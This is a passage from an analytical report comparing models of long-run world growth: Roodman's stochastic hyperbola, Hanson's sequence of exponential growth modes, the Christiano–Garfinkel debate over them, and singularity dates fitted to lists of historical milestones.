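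Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, about 80 years before their critical date. They took this as a sign that the transition to a new regime had already begun. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test. Almost any population figures after 1970 would fit it, because faster growth would mean that the critical date is approaching and slower growth would mean that the transition has started.

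### Why a shock has to affect later growth

Roodman thought the earlier fits modelled chance badly. In Kremer's regression, each period's growth is the value on the line plus an independent random error. But if growth depends on size, a plague that shrinks the population also slows its later growth, which leaves it smaller still.

The worked example from the start of the report shows how much this can matter. With B = 1 and a first doubling of 5,000 years, a population reaches ten times its original size after 9,000 years. If a plague kills 10 percent of the people at the beginning, the population reaches only 4.7 times its original size in that time, and the date at which it becomes infinite comes about 1,100 years later. Under exponential growth, the population would be only 10 percent smaller than it would have been without the plague. A hyperbolic process magnifies early luck, so the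 range of possible outcomes becomes wide and lopsided.

This makes Kremer's method inconsistent. If his equation describes growth over five years, applying it twice, with the first shock feeding into the second period, doesn't give the equation he would use for ten years. His periods ranged from a decade to hundreds of thousands of years, so no single version of the equation could be right for all of them.

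To avoid this, Roodman used stochastic calculus, the mathematics of quantities that random shocks push about at every moment. Financial economists use it to model share prices and interest rates. His equation for the change in output Y over a very short time dt is

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the hyperbolic growth equation multiplied by output. The second allows for decay at a constant rate, as skills and equipment are lost, so δ is normally negative. In the last term, dW is a random shock and σ sets its size. Dividing by Y shows that shocks to the growth rate get larger as the economy grows, in proportion to Y^(B/2). Roodman chose this form because it makes the equation solvable, and he acknowledged that it could misstate how random economic history was.

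The problem becomes solvable if we track X = Y^(−B) instead of output, Y. Along a smooth hyperbola without decay, X falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the date when output becomes infinite. With shocks, X fluctuates as it falls. Output explodes if and when X reaches zero, and mathematicians worked out the probabilities for such a process in the 1950s.

The equation therefore gives an exact probability for every later value of output from any starting value. Roodman calculated how probable each data point was given the one before, then chose the parameters that made the whole sequence most probable, a method called maximum-likelihood estimation. He tested this method on simulated histories in which B was 0.552. His estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 for Kremer's method. The comparison favours Roodman's method because he generated the histories with his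 own equation, but it shows that Kremer's method can leave much of the information in a short series unused.

### What Roodman found

Roodman's preferred series has 35 values of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He gave the oldest about a third of the weight of the newest because they are less certain. After 1950 he used one value a decade, plus 2019, because he worried that the ups and downs of annual data would make growth seem to depend less on size. He preferred not to go back before 10,000 BCE, partly because he thought that language had changed how innovation spread. Both choices affect the results:

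| Data used | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| From one million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From one million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |

B is well above zero in every row, and a statistical test firmly rejects a single exponential curve. The preferred date has a standard error of 8 years. Starting from output in 2019, the fitted equation gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes. Roodman had hoped that adding chance to the model would make infinite output only a possibility, but it was still almost certain.

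The same equation gives quite different results for other series. For population, B is 0.56, about half of Kremer's figure, and the median explosion date is 2175. For income per person, the fit is poor, and the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE. Roodman thought his equation suited both series less well than output, because both depend on things it leaves out.

With data from one million BCE and yearly figures after 1950, the equation gives early humans a 98 percent chance of never taking off. Perhaps our ancestors were very lucky, and only the descendants of a population that did take off could make this calculation. Roodman also allowed that one equation with fixed parameters might not be able to cover both the time before language and the time since.

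### How good is the fit?

Roodman ran 10,000 simulated histories from 10,000 BCE and found that actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This shows that the equation can produce a history like ours, but not that it predicts each step well, because he had chosen the parameters to fit that history and the simulated ones vary enormously. In a plot of twenty, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have still not exploded by 5000 CE.

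Roodman tested each step by checking where the value fell in the range predicted from the previous value. If the equation were right, these positions would be spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, in random order. They passed the test for even spread, but with only 35 data points that test can't detect much. They failed the test for random order (p = 0.007), because high and low positions each came in runs.

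Roodman also refitted the equation using only the data from before each date, which is the fairest of his tests. He reports in his essay that output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions based on data up to 1700. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though he had refitted the equation to include the growth before them. All four values since 1990 were at low percentiles. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the long pattern implies.

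The next table shows the size of these misses. The middle column gives the growth rate from the preferred equation, without its random term, for an economy as large as the world's at the start of each period.

| Period | Growth implied by the equation, percent a year | Actual average, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
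| 1960–1970 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

Output grew at about a quarter of the curve's implied rate in the first millennium, and at about three times the implied rate in the decades before the First World War. Defenders of the thesis can point out that output has fallen behind the curve before and then caught up. Critics can reply that errors this large leave much of history for other causes to explain.

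The agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples on a straight line when the record is plotted on logarithmic scales, with the horizontal axis counting the years before 2047. But the same scales also make a threefold difference in growth rates look small. Roodman's work, which is the most often cited for the continuity claim, supports it only partially, because it shows a long trend but the nineteenth century still stands out from that trend by his own test.

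Roodman checked whether errors in the ancient data could account for his results. Cutting the oldest output figures to about 37 percent of their value, with smaller cuts for later dates, lowered B to 0.49 and moved the explosion to 2050. Raising them by the same factor gave a B of 0.62 and an explosion in 2043. The fitted curve therefore still accelerates if all the early figures are wrong in the same direction. But this doesn't test what happens if one important figure, such as the one for the year 1, is wrong while the figures around it are right.

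### Why 2047 is not a forecast

Roodman's date of 2047 assumes faster growth than the world had when he calculated it. For an economy the size of the world's in 2019, the fitted equation implies growth of about 7 percent a year, but output grew by about 3 percent. Along a smooth hyperbola, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1 / (B × growth rate). With B at 0.55, growth of 7 percent leaves about 25 years, which roughly explains why the model's date falls in the 2040s. Growth of 2.9 percent would leave about 62 years and move the date to around 2081.

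The date also moves as new data come in. When Roodman fitted his series using data only up to 2000, the median date for the explosion was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it 16 years later. With De Long's output figures, also ending in 2000, the median date was 2022.

Roodman treats the result as an "outside view", a forecast based on how often something has happened before rather than on the details of the present case. He doesn't claim that output will become infinite in 2047 or any other year. The ordinary inside view is that population growth will slow, poorer countries will finish catching up, and world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less. Roodman wanted to see whether history gave any reason to doubt this. He thought it did, but he didn't think the outside view should replace the inside view.

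He also thought the equation must fail before output becomes infinite. It assumes inventions arrive in infinitely many tiny steps and spread around the world at once, but real inventions take time to adopt. With delays, output could still become enormous but would stay finite. The equation also keeps investment rates fixed, though people would surely change what they did if the economy started doubling every few months. It also leaves out limits on energy and natural resources.

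### From explosion to collapse

To look at resources, Roodman built a second model, with no randomness, in which technology, capital, population and skills combine to produce output, which is reinvested to increase all four. The model is very sensitive to its starting values. When population starts at 1 and the other three inputs start at 0.03117, the economy stays almost still for a very long time and then explodes around 1800. When those three inputs start at 0.03107 instead, the economy decays and never recovers.

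He then let natural resources renew themselves by 0.1 percent a year and let production use them up. At first they accumulate, because the economy is too small to do much damage, and the take-off comes about a thousand years sooner. But as output soars, production uses resources far faster than they can recover. Output in this model is the product of its inputs, each raised to some power, so it can fall sharply when one of them approaches zero, and the explosion turns into a collapse.

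Roodman hoped that this was unrealistic, since people might switch to other sources of energy or protect what was left. But the result shows that a model can reproduce a long acceleration without going to infinity. He concluded more generally that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and may go up or down. The slow-singularity thesis is usually about growth, but the same mathematics also allows decline.

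### Does the infinity come from the equation?

One objection to all these fits is that the infinity was built into the equation, so the data could change only its date. This is true if B is above zero, but the fits could also have given a B of zero or below, which would have meant no infinity. In the fits to the long record, B was always above zero.

A stronger version of the objection is that Roodman tested his curve against exponential growth, but not against growth that speeds up forever without becoming infinite, such as the growth that Lee's model describes or Henrich's implies. Rejecting a constant growth rate for the last 12,000 years is fairly easy, and few people would defend one. Rejecting it doesn't show that the acceleration was hyperbolic or rule out a few separate eras of steady growth.

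Roodman replies to the charge of mere curve-fitting by arguing that standard growth theory leads to the same equation. Robert Solow's standard model from the 1950s produces steady growth because he assumed that technology and labour grow at constant rates for reasons outside the model. If output can be invested in improving technology, as it is in factories, steady growth almost never occurs. Suppose that labour, capital, skills and technology all double in one generation. Doubling the first three would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output quadruples. With four times as much to invest, each input can triple in the next generation, and output rises ninefold.

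Growth can also explode even if ideas become harder to find. In Roodman's model, with natural resources fixed and given a tenth of the weight in production, growth remains explosive unless a 1 percent improvement in technology cuts the return on further research spending by more than 9 percent. He estimated the modern figure at about 3 percent, using a method adapted from Bloom and colleagues. This result is more favourable to acceleration than the break-even result from Kremer's simple model, mainly because land matters less in Roodman's model and because capital and skills also grow with output.

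But Solow's and Roodman's results both follow largely from their assumptions. Solow assumed that technology and labour grow steadily, and Roodman assumed that every input responds to output at fixed rates. Theory can therefore show that a hyperbola is a reasonable curve to try, but we need evidence to tell whether the inputs still respond as they once did.

The obvious problem is that richer societies no longer have more children. Roodman's second model includes this change but assumes that parents invest more in each child's skills, and that the two effects balance. If better education doesn't make up for slower population growth, the feedback is weaker than the long record suggests.

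Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy who wrote a Python version of the fitting code, gave the extrapolation limited weight for much the same reason. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), he noted that recent growth had already fallen short of the curve. He also thought that the loop between people and ideas best explained the past acceleration, and that this explanation implied the acceleration should stop once more output no longer led to more people. On this view, the curve describes the past reasonably well, but extending it makes sense only if something else can play the role that population growth did. Davidson thought that AI able to do the work of human researchers might.

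## Fitting separate growth eras, and the dispute over which model is better

World output grew too fast for Roodman's curve in the nineteenth century and has grown too slowly for it since 1990. A rival approach treats such departures as the main pattern. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, last revised December 2000) divides the past into a few long eras, each with a constant growth rate more than a hundred times that of the era before.

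### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson used De Long's preferred output series from 10,000 BCE onwards. For earlier dates he relied on two population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million in 750,000 BCE. This gave him 54 data points.

His simplest model adds up several quantities, each growing exponentially at its own rate. Suppose an economy of size 1,000 doubles every 1,000 years, and a new activity of size 1 doubles every 50 years. After 300 years the new activity is 5 percent of the total. After 500 years it is 42 percent, and after 700 years it is ten times as large as everything else. Total growth therefore stays slow for centuries and then speeds up, although each part grows at a constant rate.

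Hanson needed four such terms to fit the record, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Three look like foraging, farming and industry. He couldn't match the 58-year term, which dominates from 1730 to 1903, to any kind of economy. It seems to be there only because the change from farming to industry took longer than a simple sum allows. Leaving it out made the fit visibly much worse.

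He therefore tried a more flexible way to combine an old mode x with a new mode y, which economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form:

total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to 0 makes it very gradual. The growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and a controls how quickly the weight moves from the old mode to the new one. A high a suits activities that compete, as farmers and hunters do for land, while a low a suits activities that help each other, as when tractors free farm workers for factories.

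With this formula, three modes were enough. These are the values in Hanson's revision of May 2000:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth in output due to the mode | a at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | about 150 times | about 480-fold | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times | about 190-fold | 2.4 |
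| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times | over 580-fold by 2000 | 0.094 |

Hanson measures the speed-up for foraging against the growth of animal brains, the largest of which doubled in size about every 34 million years. He admits that brain growth is not obviously growth in output.

The date of 2020 for industry looks strange because it means the farming mode still accounted for more than half of the weighted average until then, long after most output had stopped coming from farms. Hanson suggests that the new mode may really be a scientific way of creating and spreading knowledge. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double.

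### How well the eras fit

The average error was 1.7 percent for the three-mode version, 1.8 percent for the sum of four terms, and 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. These errors are weaker evidence against the hyperbola than they appear, because much of the early record was already exponential before Hanson fitted his models. McEvedy and Jones had population double every millennium from 4000 to 1000 BCE, close to the 909-year doubling time of the model's farming mode. The foraging mode depends almost entirely on the two early estimates, and the geneticists behind them had found only that they could not reject exponential growth.

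The hyperbola in this comparison also leaves out random shocks, so it would miss the actual path by a wide margin even if the equation were correct.

Christiano objected that three exponentials fit the centuries after 1500 terribly. This is true if one mode replaces another abruptly or if the three are added up. But if the modes replace one another gradually, the model produces centuries of rising growth. The next table compares the growth rates implied by Hanson's parameters at the middle of each period with those from Roodman's equation at the start of each period.

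| Period | Hanson's three modes, percent a year | Roodman's equation, percent a year | Actual average, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2010–2019 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

The actual rates come from Roodman's series. De Long's preferred series, which Hanson used, has about 0.7 percentage points more growth a year after 1800 because it allows for new goods. The three modes still fit the decades before the First World War much better than the hyperbola does. Both models imply faster growth than the world has had since 1990. In Hanson's, growth should still be rising towards 11 percent a year. Christiano made a similar point, that a model with separate eras doesn't predict the recent slowdown either.

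Garfinkel saw no reason why growth during a transition should follow the sum of two exponentials, especially for the whole world, since industry spread from country to country in a messy way. Without that formula, the idea of a transition avoids Christiano's objection, but it is also compatible with almost any growth path after 1500.

### Projecting the next mode from two or three transitions

To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that the number of times output doubles during a mode and the amount growth speeds up at its end vary only modestly between modes. He treated each past value as one draw from an unchanging distribution. Each past speed-up therefore gives one possible doubling time for the next mode, and the number of doublings in each completed mode gives one possible start date.

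| | Sum of four terms | Three modes with a gradual transition |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the next mode | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| Date it takes over | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 1976 or 1996 |
| Date if the current mode lasts as many doublings as brain growth did | 2162 | 2072 |

Hanson preferred the version in the right-hand column and called its estimate of the next doubling time remarkably precise. But that precision reflects agreement between three numbers, one of which is about animal brains. The other model fits the same history almost equally well and allows a next mode nearly a hundred times slower. The two dates in the right-hand column that come from human history had already passed when he wrote. He got later dates, 2067, 2075 and 2120, by counting each mode's doublings only while it dominated.

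He also refitted both models using only data up to 1900. The sum of four terms predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in De Long's series. The version he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed. Hanson concluded that the method is better at estimating speeds than dates, although he tested this on only one transition, which was already well under way in 1900.

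Hanson's forecast changed between drafts. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he expected a new growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The December 2000 abstract gives a doubling time measured in days, though Hanson says there that the pattern only "weakly suggests" this.

By 2026 Hanson was using rounder figures. Foragers doubled their economy about every 250,000 years for two million years, farmers about every 1,000 years for 8,000 years, and industrial societies about every 20 years for the last 140, which makes eight, eight and seven doublings. He expected a mode of growth that doubles the economy every month or less to arrive sometime in the next century or so, if a long decline doesn't come first. Doubling every month would be about 240 times faster than industrial growth. The change from foraging to farming was that large, but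 the change from farming to industry was only 50-fold, and another change of that size would give a doubling time of about five months. Hanson now also begins the sequence with the growth of genomes. The step from genomes to brains was only about 11-fold, and repeating it would give a doubling time of nearly two years.

### Do extra parameters make a model less likely?

Garfinkel thought Hanson's three exponentials were the neatest alternative to a hyperbola. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano replied that Hanson's model should have a lower prior probability than a hyperbola. Hanson's model has eight adjustable numbers (a size and a growth rate for each exponential, plus two values of the parameter *a*), while a hyperbola has three.

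Christiano has a probabilistic reason for penalising extra parameters, beyond a taste for simplicity. Before anyone looks at the data, each parameter could have many different values, and the model's probability has to be shared among all the combinations. If five extra parameters could each take ten distinguishable values, there would be 100,000 versions of the model for every version without them. Giving the whole model's probability to the version that fits best would unfairly favour the model with more parameters.

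Whether this matters depends on how much better the larger model fits. The Bayesian information criterion, a common way of weighing fit against complexity, adds a penalty of about 4 points per parameter with 54 data points, or 20 points for five parameters. If typical errors fell from 10 percent to 1.7 percent, the better fit would improve the score by about 190 points, far more than the penalty. But the criterion assumes the errors are independent. Hanson says most of his remaining errors come from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring errors are related, and the 54 data points contain much less information than 54 independent measurements would.

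Christiano also asked why anyone considers three eras. He thought the idea came from a folk sense that there were two revolutions, and that this sense rests on the same sort of guesswork as the population figures Garfinkel rejects. Garfinkel called this a fair point, but replied that economic historians rely on much more than estimates of world output. He admitted that their evidence is also far from great and that they disagree about a lot.

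His own prior came mostly from how different the three kinds of society seem. Nomadic foragers can't accumulate much capital. Preindustrial farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, moved goods and news no faster than wind or a horse could carry them, and did almost no organised research. He also pointed to modern countries where growth surged after an obstacle, such as bad government, was removed. Perhaps premodern societies had many such obstacles.

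Christiano thought the long list weakened Garfinkel's case. If seven things affect growth and each changes at its own time, growth should rise gradually. A jump requires them to change together, and the list doesn't explain why they would. Garfinkel answered that one can believe they changed within the same few centuries without knowing why, and that historians often describe chains in which one change leads to the next. He found these explanations unsatisfying, but he didn't find a larger population satisfying as a cause either.

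Hanson and Christiano disagreed less about the start of farming. Christiano accepted that it could in principle cause a real break in growth, because total food is the food people find plus the food they make. If found food hardly grows and farmed food grows steadily, total growth jumps when farmed food becomes the larger part. This is a small-scale version of Hanson's sum of exponentials. Christiano saw no equally simple reason for a break in the last 10,000 years.

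The argument about parameters works well against Hanson's model, which makes exact claims. Garfinkel thought that if growth was not hyperbolic, then growth in each era was most likely messy, with a rough limit on its speed. The argument works less well against this view, which has no parameters to count. But the view also predicts very little, and Christiano said that adding such unpredictable revolutions only moved him towards saying that growth sometimes accelerates and might do so again soon.

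### Judging a fit without a model of the errors

Roodman thought the discussion lacked a way to judge which model fits better. Anyone can propose that population equals some function of time plus an error. The function could even trace the Manhattan skyline, because the error term absorbs any gap between the function and the data. The claim becomes testable only when someone specifies how the errors should behave, for instance that they are independent and average zero.

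His example is an S-curve that levels off in 1950 while population keeps growing. Every later error is then positive, which would be very unlikely if the errors were independent. This pattern shows that the curve has the wrong shape, even if each error is small. Neither Hanson's paper nor Garfinkel's essay includes such an error model. Garfinkel had dismissed Kremer's main regressions as showing only that growth had increased. Roodman thought this dismissal went too far, because Kremer had checked how his errors behaved.

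Garfinkel conceded that he had never said what would confirm or refute the hypothesis. He also accepted that he had mixed up two versions of it, one in which B is 1 and one in which B is anything above 0. He proposed as a condition that the estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5, given accurate population data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a plausible treatment of chance.

He had already run a regression on the existing population figures up to 1700, assuming normally distributed errors. The interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. It includes 0, which corresponds to exponential growth, and ends just below the 0.56 that Roodman estimated for population over the full record. So the figures don't show whether growth accelerated during the farming era, and they are only weak evidence against acceleration as strong as Roodman found. Garfinkel said the result had little effect on his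 views because the data are so bad.

Roodman made a similar concession about his own method. He wrote that, with data of this quality, it isn't obvious that elaborate mathematics gives more insight than an informal argument. His demand for an error model is still reasonable, since an informal argument about fit has the same problem but makes it harder to see.

### Are episodes different from noise?

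If growth is random enough, a single accelerating process will have some fast centuries, which people will later call revolutions. Christiano suspected that the two views might differ only in taste. One person says growth depends on complicated local events, and the other represents those events with a random term.

The two models predict different growth within an era. If farming was a separate mode, the growth rate should have stayed about the same as the number of farmers increased. If one hyperbola covers the whole record, the rate should have risen. In Kremer's table, population grew by about 0.066 percent a year between 4000 and 1000 BCE and by about 0.061 percent between the years 1 and 1500, when there were roughly 14 times as many people. With a B of 0.55, the hyperbola predicts that the rate would have more than quadrupled. These figures aren't strong evidence for a separate farming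 mode, however, because the first comes from a rule McEvedy and Jones used and the second depends on their low total for the year 1.

Roodman built his model partly to find out whether the apparent revolutions could be noise around one trend. He said that, within the model's structure, they could not, because its predictions missed the data at points such as 1820. He accepted that acceleration may best be seen as a series of episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are over.

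Roodman objects that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, means that every later revolution was already present at the start, only too small to notice. In Hanson's version with four terms, the industrial term doubles every 15 years and becomes the largest in 1903. Traced back to the year 1000, that term would represent a world industry producing far less than one cent's worth of goods a year. Roodman also notes that Hanson's formula gives output as a function of time, without explaining how the present state of the economy determines what happens next.

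Hanson interprets his model more loosely. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* suggests that a new mode becomes possible only when the economy under the previous mode reaches an "enabling scale", which is some minimum size, density or level of technology. This is more sensible than assuming an industrial sector worth less than a cent, but the formula he fitted doesn't include such a threshold.

The disagreement over episodes also affects how much each period counts as evidence. Someone who expects a fixed chance of acceleration per century will give most weight to the long farming era. Christiano instead expected a roughly fixed chance each time output doubles. World output doubled about nine times between 10,000 BCE and 1820 and six to seven times in the next two centuries, so on his view those two centuries should get almost as much weight as the previous twelve millennia.

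Counting by doublings also makes recent stagnation harder to dismiss. One objection to Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* is that world output has doubled about four times since 1955, when it was growing by almost 6 percent a year, yet its growth rate has fallen by almost half. Earlier in history, four doublings always brought a clear rise in the underlying rate. Christiano agreed that decades of slow growth should raise the estimated chance of stagnation.

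By the end, the three men's views were closer than their models. Christiano accepted provisionally that the data can't show whether growth accelerated much before the Industrial Revolution, and didn't trust the explosion dates from Roodman's equation. His own reading of history was "maybe, maybe not". Garfinkel thought a transition was at least comparably plausible to a noisy hyperbola, but not necessarily much more plausible. This is considerably weaker than the claim in his essay's summary that there is approximately nothing to suggest a long hyperbolic trend.

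### Is the break an illusion?

The physicist Ron Nielsen takes the opposite position to Hanson. He argues that the apparent break between long stagnation and sudden take-off is an illusion that comes from plotting hyperbolas on ordinary axes. He recommends plotting the reciprocal, 1 divided by the size of the population or economy. For a hyperbola with a B of 1, the reciprocal falls in a straight line, so a real change in the pattern would show up as a bend.

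Kremer's population figures give this idea some support. With population in billions, its reciprocal falls by 0.41 per century between 1500 and 1800, by 0.50 in the nineteenth century and by 0.47 per century from 1900 to 1960, so a plot of it is close to a straight line through the whole Industrial Revolution. But the line bends sharply in earlier periods. The reciprocal falls by 2.6 per century between 3000 and 1000 BCE, and by only 0.24 per century between the years 1 and 1500.

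Hanson's gradual transition would look smooth through the nineteenth century as well. Output also supports Nielsen's argument less well than population does, because it grew faster in that century than Roodman's hyperbola predicts.

### Would the pattern survive a different history?

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on long-term forecasting at Oxford, proposed a test for models that describe a pattern without giving its cause. The test is whether the pattern would still have appeared if the past had been different in some small, plausible way. If not, the pattern is probably a coincidence and a poor guide to the future. He calls models that pass the test "counterfactually resilient".

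If industry had taken off in Song China around 1100, about 650 years before it did in Britain, the farming mode would have been less than one doubling shorter, at 909 years per doubling. Even a large change in dates therefore has little effect on the number of doublings per mode, mainly because several centuries of farming count for little when measured in doublings. Under Hanson's idea of an enabling scale, this stability would not be just an accident, since a war or plague that shrank the economy would delay the next mode.

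The speed-up is much less secure. The model doesn't explain why industrial output doubles every 6 years rather than every 60. If it had doubled every 60, growth would have sped up 15-fold instead of 144-fold, and the next mode's projected doubling time would range from about three months to four years, depending on which past speed-up it repeated. The forecast of a doubling time in weeks therefore depends on the size of the speed-up, for which Hanson has no cause.

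Kremer's model does better on this test because it gives a reason for growth to speed up again after a setback. But its dates aren't resilient either, since Roodman's simulated histories take off thousands of years apart even though they all follow the same equation.

### Why separate eras leave room for another acceleration

Hanson concluded that growth could still explode even if his account of the past is right. In his model the growth rate has already jumped more than a hundredfold at least twice, and it could do so again. Even if the next growth mode doubled output only every two years and lasted for twenty doublings, more than any earlier mode, it would be over in forty years.

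Roodman adds that if the pattern keeps repeating, growth again reaches infinity in a finite time. If the next mode doubled every 2.3 weeks and lasted for eight doublings, it would be over in about 18 weeks. If the mode after that were 150 times faster, it would last less than a day. Each later mode would be shorter still, so the whole infinite series would end within about five months. Hanson didn't predict this, and thought physical limits would stop growth first.

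The staircase and the hyperbolic curve are similar over long enough periods. In Hanson's figures, output grew about 480-fold during the foraging era, and the growth rate then rose about 250-fold. Output grew about 190-fold during the farming era, and the growth rate then rose about 140-fold. A hyperbola with a B of about 0.9 would produce roughly the same increases without the steps. The models differ within each era, where the growth rate is steady on the staircase but keeps rising on the hyperbola. If the staircase model is right, people living within an era could not tell from the growth rate that the next rise was coming.

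Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used Hanson's projection to argue that his own view of the coming century didn't depend on continuous acceleration. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he says the long-run record fits acceleration reasonably well, but ambiguously. He thinks that even if better data favoured separate growth modes, the best forecast would still give a good chance of explosive growth this century. He concedes that his case would then be somewhat weaker, and that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern.

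Garfinkel accepted part of this. He thought that if the growth rate has jumped twice, a forecaster who knew nothing else should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent, but below the near-certainty that comes from extending a hyperbola. This estimate does not specify when the jump would happen. The first jump came after roughly two million years and the second several thousand years later, so the number of past jumps is little help in predicting whether another will come in a particular century, unless one also accepts Hanson's rule that growth modes last a similar number of doublings.

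A weaker argument doesn't depend on either model. Tom Davidson's Coefficient Giving report *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues that growth has increased greatly over history and nobody fully understands why, so it would be strange to rule out another increase just because growth has been steady for 120 years. This is a good reason not to treat 3 percent growth as permanent. But it doesn't give a date or speed for another increase, and Garfinkel noted that a recent rise in something's growth rate usually comes from a single change of phase, so extending the rise tends to give bad predictions.

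## Lists of historical milestones and the futurists who use them

Some futurists measure acceleration by the time between major events in history, such as the first farms, writing and the steam engine, rather than by population or output figures. If the gaps keep shrinking, they ask when the gaps would reach zero. One advantage of this method is that archaeologists know when people began to farm much better than they know how many people there were. The list can also go back long before humans, to the origin of life. However, choosing which events count as major requires judgment.

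### Kurzweil's chart and the lists behind it

The best-known example is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005). It plots about twenty events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The gaps shrink from two billion years at the start to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web, and the points lie close to a straight line.

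Some entries are odd, such as "art, early cities", which the chart puts before agriculture, though the first cities came thousands of years after the first farms. Kurzweil anticipated the suspicion that he had picked events to suit his line, so he plotted fifteen lists of key events, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Dates often differ between the lists, which makes the line thicker, but it slopes the same way. He also plotted 28 milestones that the physicist Theodore Modis had compiled by merging similar events from different lists.

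This is a fair answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but the fifteen lists are not independent. Two are by Modis, who compiled his from several of the others. Some come from specialists in human origins, who naturally include more events from the last few million years. Combining lists removes mistakes that differ from one list to another, but it can't remove a habit that all the compilers share.

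The Russian physicist Alexander Panov drew up a separate list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life four billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev found that Panov and Modis had worked without knowing of each other and had no source in common. Their lists differ so much that only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both. Modis dates the extinction of the dinosaurs to 54.6 million years ago, for example, whereas Panov gives the usual 66 million.

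Panov assumed that each phase of history was shorter than the last by a constant factor, which he estimated at 2.67. If one phase lasted 1,000 years, the next would last about 375 and the one after that about 140. Like the doubling times in hyperbolic growth, the lengths of the phases add up to a finite total, and by Panov's calculation the sequence ended in 2004.

### Korotayev's equation

Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to both lists. He turned each gap between events into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years became 0.01 events a year, and looked for the date at which the rate would become infinite.

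| List | Events | Best-fitting equation for events per year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, used by Kurzweil | 27 | 2.05 / (2029 − year) | 2029 |
| Panov | 20 | 1.89 / (2027 − year)^1.01 | 2027 |

Each equation accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in its list. The numerator of about 2 means that each gap between events is about half the time left before the final date. With 2,000 years left, the next event comes after about 1,000 years, and with 200 years left, it comes after about 100. Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential, but Korotayev shows that an exponential curve fits the list badly.

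Korotayev had many objections to the events Modis and Panov chose and the dates they gave them. He began to take the lists seriously only when two such different ones gave nearly the same equation, with almost the same singularity date that von Foerster had found for population. He also reports Alexey Fomin's calculation that world population grew roughly 2.5- to 2.8-fold between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, close to the factor by which the gaps shrank. In Kremer's model, equal multiples of population correspond to equal percentage improvements in technology, so the revolutions could be technological steps of similar size. This is the best reason to think the lists measure something real, though it covers only the human part of Panov's list and relies on the usual guesses about past population.

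The agreement about dates is less impressive, because the date of the singularity depends almost entirely on the last few gaps. Moving that date by twenty years makes no difference to how well the curve fits the Jurassic. Panov's last gap runs from 1950 to 1991, and the fitted equation turns those 41 years into a date of about 2024. If he had left out 1991 and put his next revolution in 2007, the gap would have been 57 years and the date about 2053.

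Korotayev reads these dates as a sign of an inflection point, not an explosion, because population left the same kind of curve about fifty years before the curve's singularity date. He thinks change has already begun to slow. Others who work with milestones agree. Modis puts the fastest change at around 2000, Sergey Grinchenko calculated a singularity in 1981 and treats the years since as a period of deceleration, and Panov later studied the slowing of science and technology.

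The lists can hardly settle whether this is right. Modis dates his last milestone, the internet and the human genome, to about 1995. If the fitted equation still held, the next three milestones would have come in about 2012, 2020 and 2024. People could disagree about whether any events in those years qualify, because nobody knows yet which recent events will matter. Korotayev's evidence for a slowdown comes from population, output and measures of innovation.

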